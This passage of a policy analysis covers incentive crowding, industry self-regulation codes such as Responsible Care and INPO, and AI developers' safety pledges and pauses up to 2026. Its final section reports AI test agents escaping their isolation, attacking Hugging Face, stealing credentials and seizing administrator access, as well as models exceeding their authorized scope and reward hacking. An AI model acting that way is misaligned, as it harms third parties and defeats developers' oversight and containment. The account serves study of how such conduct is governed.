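Titmuss also worried about what happens when a whole society comes to treat blood as something to buy. The trials cannot test that, because they only involved a charity offering gift cards for a few months. But they are strong evidence against the assumption that offering people money to help a good cause usually makes things worse.

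### Which mechanism to use first

In *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, Goodman and Jinks applied the idea of crowding to states. They were responding to the "spiral model" of Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, in which a government moves through five stages: repression, denial, tactical concessions, acceptance of the norm's authority, and conduct that consistently follows it. In this model, self-interested adaptation, argument and habit all help move a government through these stages.

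Goodman and Jinks object that the model treats the mechanisms as broadly complementary. Research in this tradition does mention backlash, in which outside pressure provokes defiance, but they consider backlash only the most obvious harmful interaction. A penalty may also change officials' reasons for keeping a rule without the officials noticing. Researchers who look only for open defiance would miss this change, and would be surprised when the reform collapsed after the penalty ended. Goodman and Jinks therefore ask researchers to study how each mechanism affects the others, how their order matters, and how treaty design could reduce the harm. They also discuss whether findings from the behavioural sciences should affect models of human rights change at all.

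In the spiral model, pressure comes before real argument, and this order has some merit. A government that does not care about a norm has no commitment for a penalty to weaken, so a penalty can do little harm at this stage. If pressure forces the government to make concessions, it may also let in foreign judges, who can then argue with its officials. But the officials may come to see the norm as a foreign demand, and if that attitude lasts, the judges will find them harder to persuade.

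When a partner argues for a norm before applying pressure, officials have a chance to accept it freely. But a penalty introduced later also affects the officials who were convinced, and it could weaken their commitment more because they had more to begin with. The partner could reduce this risk by threatening only governments that remained unconvinced.

In some of Kelley's cases, European organizations added a membership condition after years of argument had failed. These cases are poor evidence on whether incentives crowd out commitment, because governments that had refused for years probably had little commitment to lose. Whether their reforms would last after accession is a separate question.

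To test the effect of order, a researcher would need to find similar governments that faced the same argument and the same penalty in opposite orders, and follow them after the penalty ended. Such cases are probably rare, because organizations tend to threaten early when they expect a government to resist and to rely on argument when they expect it to agree.

### Do ministries and firms react like parents?

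Nearly all this evidence concerns individuals making small decisions about their own time or money. A ministry might react less strongly because it has a budget to protect and rules to follow, and no official pays the tariff personally. Large companies routinely treat fines as costs, so they may have little sense of duty for another fine to weaken.

But an organization could lose its motive without anyone in it changing their mind, if a penalty takes the decision away from the people who had that motive. The justice minister deals with long detention while it is a question of rights, but once a tariff is at stake, the trade minister may take over and consider only what the tariff would cost. A fine on an AI developer could likewise move a safety question from its researchers to its lawyers. A penalty could also have the opposite effect, by giving a justice minister whom colleagues had ignored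 a strong argument to use in cabinet.

Some direct evidence comes from organizations. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite a natural experiment in Norway, where fines meant to shorten hospital stays lengthened them instead. English hospitals, by contrast, responded well to a policy meant to make their managers feel shame or pride. This suggests that some organizations care more about their standing than about a modest fine. But the two countries' hospitals differed in many other ways, so the contrast does not show that shame works better than money.

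In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Ten times as many firefighters as the year before called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. Over the next year, total sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. The firefighters seem to have been angry about the limit, but they may also have been angry about losing their bonuses, or have come to treat the 15 days as an allowance to use up.

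Membership conditions succeeded in Kelley's study, so it is unlikely that incentives usually backfire with states. Any crowding out there must have been much smaller than the direct effect. But EU membership is an exceptionally large reward, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a modest cut in aid. Brazil cancelled its military aid agreement after American criticism, which looks more like the resentment of control seen in some experiments, although we cannot tell from one case how common that reaction is.

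### Choosing incentives that do less damage

By this calculation, a sender has good reason to avoid small penalties, at least against governments that already accept the norm. This is a problem for international law, because the enforcement deficit tends to keep expected penalties small. If the cabinet thinks a $100 million tariff has a 5% chance of taking effect, the expected penalty is only $5 million, yet announcing the tariff may be enough to make the cabinet treat detention as a trade question.

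Who imposes the penalty may matter as much as its size. The experiments in which players pay to punish free riders suggest that a sanction is more likely to strengthen a motive if it comes from peers who bear some of the cost. If the trading partner's own textile makers would profit from the tariff, officials have an obvious reason to doubt that the partner cares about prisoners. A decision by a court, or by all the members of a regional organization, would be harder to dismiss as self-interested. The sender could instead offer a reward, which officials are less likely to see as hostile. But rewards can weaken a motive too, as they did for the toddlers who received a toy.

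Another way to limit the damage is to leave the target some choice over the solution, as the European organizations usually did. This should provoke less resentment than dictating the text of a law, and it lets officials claim the reform as their own.

The sender can also give reasons for the penalty and present it as a response to a wrong, so that officials do not see it as a charge for a service. According to Kranton's (2021) review of *The Moral Economy*, Bowles concludes that policymakers who consider how incentives and social norms interact can make them reinforce each other. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reach a similar conclusion about well-designed fines and subsidies. Their evidence comes mostly from games between individuals, so these are sensible precautions for a treaty rather than proven methods.

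Deciding how to word a penalty is harder. A threat deters best when the target knows exactly what will happen, but the parents in Haifa may have become less careful once they knew that they faced only a small fine. To address this, a treaty could set a fixed penalty for a first violation and state that repeated violations will bring something more serious, such as suspension of membership. That would help only if the members were prepared to impose the heavier penalty, because a government that broke the rule several times and received only the fixed one would soon learn to expect nothing worse.

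## Industry codes of conduct and their effect on firms

Trade associations sometimes ask their members to follow rules that no law requires. Firms can also write such self-regulatory codes on their own, as AI developers have done with their safety pledges. Industry-wide codes are puzzling because a firm can enjoy much of what a trade association wins from government, such as a lower tax, without joining or following its rules. Jennifer Nash, who has studied environmental codes in the United States, finds that associations have imposed them only in industries that the public and the government think lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

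### Why firms adopt codes

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Apart from people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company with an excellent record suffered for its competitors' accidents and could do little about it alone.

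A bad shared reputation can also lead to new laws, so firms may adopt a code in the hope of avoiding them. Joining may bring lighter treatment under existing laws too. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of the chemical industry's code had fewer planned inspections than non-members but were no less likely to be inspected overall. Membership may also help in court, where a company can argue that it followed its industry's accepted practice.

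Other firms join to satisfy buyers or investors. The chemical code calls for members to audit their suppliers' environmental performance, so a small supplier may have to improve to keep a large customer. Some firms copy their peers. Research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley on thousands of public companies, described on the sociology website The Society Pages, found that environmental ratings affected pollution by both the rated companies and their peers.

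A company that signed up to an industry code to head off a new law has less reason to follow the code once the bill has failed, just as a coerced government has less reason to comply once the pressure ends. A company that signed up to please a customer has to do only as much as the customer can check.

### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organizations similar. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other organizations that a firm depends on. Mimetic pressure leads a firm to copy others when it is unsure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, for example when safety engineers with the same training bring the same standards to every company that hires them.

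Coercive, mimetic and normative pressures on firms only partly match Goodman and Jinks's categories of coercion, acculturation and persuasion. King and Lenox count embarrassment at a closed meeting of chief executives as informal coercion, but Goodman and Jinks would call it acculturation unless the executives fear lost sales. A firm that copies others may be learning from them or conforming, and the same is true of an engineer who follows a professional standard.

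Profit and competition affect all three mechanisms. Suppose a chemical sells for $100 a tonne and costs $95 to make, and a cleaner process would add $8 to that cost. A manager persuaded that the pollution is wrong would lose $3 a tonne by switching, unless customers paid more or competitors had to switch too. The manager may therefore welcome a penalty for polluters, because it would also bind competitors who are not persuaded. A government that gives up long detention, by contrast, does not have to worry about a rival driving it out of business.

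Competition also complicates acculturation, because the executives whose respect a manager wants are often rivals who would gain from the manager's difficulties and may not want to share techniques that would help. But firms sometimes need no pressure because complying is profitable. For example, a plant can sometimes pollute less and earn more by wasting less of an expensive raw material, and then it only needs to learn how.

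### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning, which together listed over 100 management practices.

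The codes required firms to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each member firm graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any firm for failing to meet the codes, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another. It relied instead on thousands of meetings a year, where leading firms could share techniques and put pressure on laggards. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme was therefore a fairly good test of whether embarrassment, new values and shared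 knowledge can change firms without formal penalties.

From 1987 to 1996, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The members were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the plants.

American plants above a certain size have to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used 246 of these chemicals and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount. This meant a firm could not get a good score just by having small plants or making cleaner products.

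They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In their basic model, members' scores relative to their sector improved more slowly. When they adjusted for each firm's lasting characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, the adjusted comparison is based on little data, because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

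The industry's total pollution fell by nearly half, and it fell faster after 1990 than before. But members improved no faster than they had before Responsible Care, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed critics' attention to the firms outside it. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

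Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were. If so, they may have improved slowly partly because their pollution was already low and harder to cut. The study measured only toxic releases, one part of what the codes covered.

### Adverse selection and free riding

A code without penalties tends to suffer from *adverse selection*, in which the firms that most want to join are the ones other members least want. *Moral hazard* arises after joining, when a firm makes less effort because nobody can see or punish its failures. In both cases the firm is free riding, since it benefits from the industry's better reputation while others do the work of improving it.

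Suppose membership of a code costs $2 million a year in dues and paperwork. Being able to call itself a member is worth $3 million to a dirty firm, which has many critics to calm, and $1 million to a clean firm, which has few. The code also calls for members to cut their pollution, which the clean firm has already done but which would cost the dirty firm $4 million.

| Choice | Dirty firm's gain or loss ($ million) | Clean firm's gain or loss ($ million) |
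|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Join and meet the code | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Join without cutting pollution | 3 − 2 = +1 | (already clean) |

Only the dirty firm joins, and it does not clean up. If an auditor could expel firms that ignored the code, the dirty firm would stay out. Membership would then be a more reliable sign of good conduct, and the clean firm would join if this made membership worth more than $2 million to it. But a code that admits only firms that are already clean may do little to reduce pollution. To reduce it, the code needs to make membership valuable enough for dirty firms to pay for the clean-up.

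Members of Responsible Care fit part of this description. In 1990 they tended to pollute more than other firms in their sectors, and to operate in dirtier sectors. They were also larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known to the business students whom King and Lenox surveyed. A company such as Du Pont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that joining could make sense even if others did nothing. Large dirty firms may also have joined because they had more to learn.

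The membership did not get steadily worse, although a simple model of adverse selection predicts that it would. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving or that dirty firms were rushing to join. Since the trade association required members to adopt the code, they may have stayed for its lobbying or other services.

### Members' pollution and accidents

As with treaties, selection makes a simple comparison of members with non-members misleading. In this case, dirty firms were more likely to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms.

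One of their methods relies on companies joining Responsible Care as a whole, not plant by plant. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the code then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join, but the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change pollution from its plant in Louisiana. Conditions at a company's other plants can therefore help predict membership without directly affecting the plant under study. For companies with only one plant, they used other predictors, including whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

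They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants of non-members. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of lost progress. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of a plant's operations, rose by 15.1%.

These estimates assume that the predictors affect pollution only through membership. Dow might also use a cleaner process from New Jersey in Louisiana, but that would make membership look better than it was, so it is unlikely to explain the harmful effect. Long-standing members of the trade association are a greater concern, because they may have differed from newer firms in ways the data do not capture. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised pollution intensity on average, but the increase could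 have been due to chance. The evidence that the programme failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

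The size of the effect is uncertain, but both methods suggest that a code without formal penalties prevented some accidents. One possible reason is that firms already wanted to avoid them. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas routine pollution mostly harms people outside the company. A firm that learns about a safer valve at an industry meeting has its own reasons to install it. If this is right, codes work best for sharing knowledge, and they need more outside pressure when good conduct costs a firm more than the firm gains from it.

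### What certification changed

In 2002 the industry announced that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added security rules that outsiders would verify. It made certification by an outside auditor mandatory from 2005. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that firms in any industry can adopt, also requires outside auditing.

Andrew King, who studied the programme with Lenox, had reason to expect better results. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that more successful programmes often use third parties to check members. He also cites a federal report that credited his research with helping Responsible Care fulfil its promise.

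Later studies do not support this optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

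Certification may have failed because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without checking how much waste it has eliminated. If so, certification had the same weakness as the original codes. The studies may also have missed an early improvement if members started cleaning up when the association announced the new system, before certification became compulsory. They don't rule out a small effect, but the absence of a clear one makes it hard to argue that Responsible Care's only problem was the lack of an outside auditor.

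### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry set up a much more demanding system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended what became the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies that run nuclear plants founded and paid for it. According to a report published by the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they recognized that the actions of any one of them affected them all.

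INPO inspects every nuclear site every 24 months. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* counted 66 sites run by 26 companies and reported that an inspection takes five to six weeks. The inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, so a manager has to answer questions from people who do the same job. The inspectors look for excellence in running the plant, a higher standard than obeying the law.

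James Ellis, INPO's former head, says it holds members to account through numerical grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates, among other things. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the results, where those with poorly performing plants explain to their peers what went wrong and how they will fix it. One executive told Claims Journal that when INPO's CEO calls, you call him back immediately.

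These meetings rely on acculturation. The grades give the other executives a specific result to disapprove of, and those executives know enough about nuclear plants to recognize a bad excuse. Because the grades are confidential, a company can discuss its failures without revealing them to its critics, but the public has to trust the industry to act on what it learns.

Material penalties support this social pressure. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that after Three Mile Island the companies realized that American liability law made them one another's insurers, so a careless operator could cost the others money. He thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. One company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength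 and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020), so a plant it refused would have few alternatives.

The NRC can also shut down a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered the plant to close. INPO therefore does not need to impose the heaviest penalty itself, and members know that persistent failure could lead to closure.

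### Whether INPO made reactors safer

The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study King and Lenox discuss, claimed that INPO was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. This claim is hard to test statistically. In concentrated industries almost all firms tend to join such a programme at the same time, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, so there are no similar non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so it is hard to separate INPO's effect from the effects of these changes.

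The absence of another severe accident is only weak evidence that INPO works. If each reactor had a one in 3,000 chance of a severe accident each year, a hundred reactors would have a 37% chance of running for 30 years without one. If INPO halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61%. Thirty years without a severe accident would therefore be more likely if INPO works, but unsurprising if it did nothing.

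More frequent events, such as unplanned shutdowns, give researchers more to measure, but researchers would still need to separate INPO's effect from those of new equipment and stricter regulation. Ellis's account of why the system works is useful, but he ran INPO and has an obvious interest in its reputation.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered whether the oil industry could copy INPO. It called for self-policing "as an important supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. But oil drilling involves many more firms than nuclear power, and they use different methods, move from place to place and have trade secrets to protect. Collective action by oil executives would also raise antitrust concerns that regulated electricity companies face less often.

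The conditions that helped INPO could change in the nuclear industry too. In Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO says its work helps new companies entering the business as well as existing operators. If more of these companies compete, they may become less willing to share what they know or accept pressure from their rivals.

### Why one code may work better than another

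Responsible Care and INPO both held meetings where firms could share knowledge and embarrass laggards. King and Lenox think the greatest difference was that "informed outsiders" could punish individual nuclear companies. INPO could report a particular plant to a regulator with the power to close it. Chemical companies also faced a threat of regulation, but a new law would have applied to the whole industry, so a laggard could hope that its competitors would do enough to prevent it.

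| Feature | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | firms assessed themselves | the institute inspects every site, with help from other companies' staff |
| Consequences of poor conduct | private pressure, with expulsion possible but unused | a bad grade before peers, higher insurance costs and possible action by the regulator |
| Size of industry | about 180 members and over a thousand other firms | about 26 companies |
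| Competition | often strong | weaker, because the government regulated many operators' prices |
| Evidence of effect | no clear cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents | favourable case study, but no good comparison group |

The two programmes differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature matters most. Frequent inspections might work without the regulator's support, or the regulator might have achieved the same improvement without INPO. A small group of companies that do not compete closely might behave well under almost any system. Nuclear operators also had more to lose from another company's accident, which could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

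The evidence most strongly supports the limited conclusion that self-assessment without a credible penalty is a poor way to make firms reduce pollution when doing so costs them money. Several studies of Responsible Care support this, though they all cover the same industry in the same country. The accident results suggest that a code without credible penalties can still help when firms benefit from better conduct.

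The case for combining expert inspections with penalties for individual firms rests mainly on theory and on INPO's reputation. An industry could test it by introducing inspections at some randomly chosen plants and penalties at others before extending both to all plants. Few industries are likely to agree to this, since the firms in the stricter group would bear costs that their competitors avoided.

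## What has moved AI developers to adopt, keep or drop safety commitments

AI developers' safety pledges have so far resembled the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than the nuclear operators' institute. The companies write most of the rules themselves and largely judge their own performance, and for years a company that broke a pledge faced no specific penalty. But developers have changed both their pledges and their conduct several times since 2023, and the timing gives some evidence of why.

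### Pledges from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary pledges to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledges included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could and could not do, and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the pledges.

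The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published in May 2024, were more demanding. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below that level, according to the text quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The law firm Freshfields notes that the details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

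The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is only partly voluntary, because a company that refuses to sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act and find another way to show that it does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The European Commission had told companies that signing would mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, so a signature is weak evidence that a company believes in what the code asks for.

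On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also didn't name a common auditor or a testing method.

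Imitation probably helped the Seoul pledges spread. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the pledges drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The pledges' deadline seems to have mattered too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, and more than half of those companies had announced theirs in 2025.

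However, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a safety policy by November 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier list, names Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) among those without one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging both companies to publish one. Neither faced any obvious penalty for the delay.

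All six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, published safety frameworks. Concern for their standing with close peers would explain this. But the six are also among the largest developers and had the most to fear from new laws, so a material motive would explain it equally well.

### How well companies kept their pledges

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for all sixteen companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

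The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which can also help market the models.

A company could score low and still have kept its pledges, because most of them did not require it to publish evidence. A company with excellent security would score zero for it if it kept its measures secret. Some high scores are equally weak evidence of compliance, since companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images even if their models produced neither.

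The companies that signed the pledges in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the others 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' practices already fitted the pledges better. The same selection problem makes it hard to measure the effect of treaties. They did not compare companies' conduct before and after signing, so their scores cannot show whether the pledges changed it.

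The Seoul frameworks are even harder to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

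The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C; Meta a D+; and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral came last even though it had signed both the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code, so signing is evidently a poor guide to a company's safety practices.

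These grades reflect the experts' opinion of a company's practices, not whether it keeps its promises, and a panel with different views might have been more lenient. But the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anyone can check this finding by comparing the companies' published policies with earlier versions.

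### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced such binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

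Anthropic's leaders still seem to believe in the danger, but their view of what one company could achieve by stopping has apparently changed. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company's public warnings became sharper as its commitments became weaker, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%.

A company could sincerely argue for the change on safety grounds, because a pause by one careful company might only let less careful ones take the lead. It also has a commercial reason, because it would lose customers if it paused. If a joint pause became possible, a company that was sincerely worried about careless rivals should accept intrusive inspections to make it work, while one that was mainly worried about revenue should find reasons to object to the terms.

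Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. But their support depends on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and the Future of Life Institute adds that neither proposal settles what would trigger a pause or who would judge it. An endorsement with so many conditions commits the companies to little, so it does not show which motive is stronger.

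Acculturation may also have led companies to drop commitments, since abandoning a pledge brings less shame once several leading companies have weakened it. The institute describes the overall retreat but does not trace which companies followed which, so this is a guess.

Anthropic did keep another commitment when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. It refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have agreed, although the refusal may have raised Anthropic's standing with employees and customers. The two decisions are compatible if Anthropic's leaders thought the company could survive losing a contract but not losing its place among the leading developers.

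### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

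OpenAI then announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, paused some higher-risk training as well (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

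No known law required these pauses, and both companies had already weakened their promises to pause. They therefore did more than their written commitments required, which is the opposite of decoupling. They probably did so partly because the incidents gave them new information. OpenAI's managers now had records of what their agents had done, rather than just a policy threshold for a danger that might never arise.

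OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode that supports this explanation. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and suspended access while it developed new ones. Outsiders could not have seen these failures, so fear of criticism does not easily explain the decision. But OpenAI published the account on 20 July, a day before it revealed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, and may have wanted to look careful.

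The later pauses are harder to interpret because OpenAI was by then under public scrutiny and also had a direct interest in controlling agents that could take over its own systems. Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, developers may quickly fix failures that damage them but act more slowly on risks that fall mostly on other people.

The delay was also short. By December, the safety company Gray Swan was reporting results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. That model had the lowest rate of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task) of the models compared, at 0.8% over 25 scenarios. This is consistent with OpenAI having used the delay to correct its models' behaviour, but the improvement can't be measured without a figure for GPT-6.1 Astra.

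### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training and question staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same.

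Altman made his promise quickly, but OpenAI did not announce agreements with evaluators until 16 November. This suggests that he acted more out of concern for OpenAI's standing than from careful study of the proposal. Both companies had recent incidents to explain, and refusing would have made OpenAI look less willing than its closest rival to let outsiders check its work. A wish to avoid regulation could also have led him to promise so quickly.

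Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* attributes this to fears that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

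If material interests were driving the companies, we would expect them to talk about principle in public and cost in private, as they did. Their pledges may still have been sincere, because a company can want outside scrutiny and also fear losing its secrets. How it resolves this conflict is better evidence of its motives than the pledge itself.

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. A consultant that hopes for more contracts from a developer has a reason to assess it leniently.

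OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to make it. Some terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

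Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Apollo's team will work at OpenAI for four months and Transluce's for six weeks. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of them will check whether it follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so a company that has promised more can cite it to justify doing less than it promised.

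Even willing companies may leave evaluators too little time. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Evaluation methods are also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers say that test results often fail to predict how a model will behave in the real world. If so, giving evaluators better access would not be enough for the public to know whether a model is safe.

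### Pressure from employees

Amodei made his pledge after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The timing suggests that the departures influenced him, but the company had also just disclosed several incidents, so the departures may not have been decisive.

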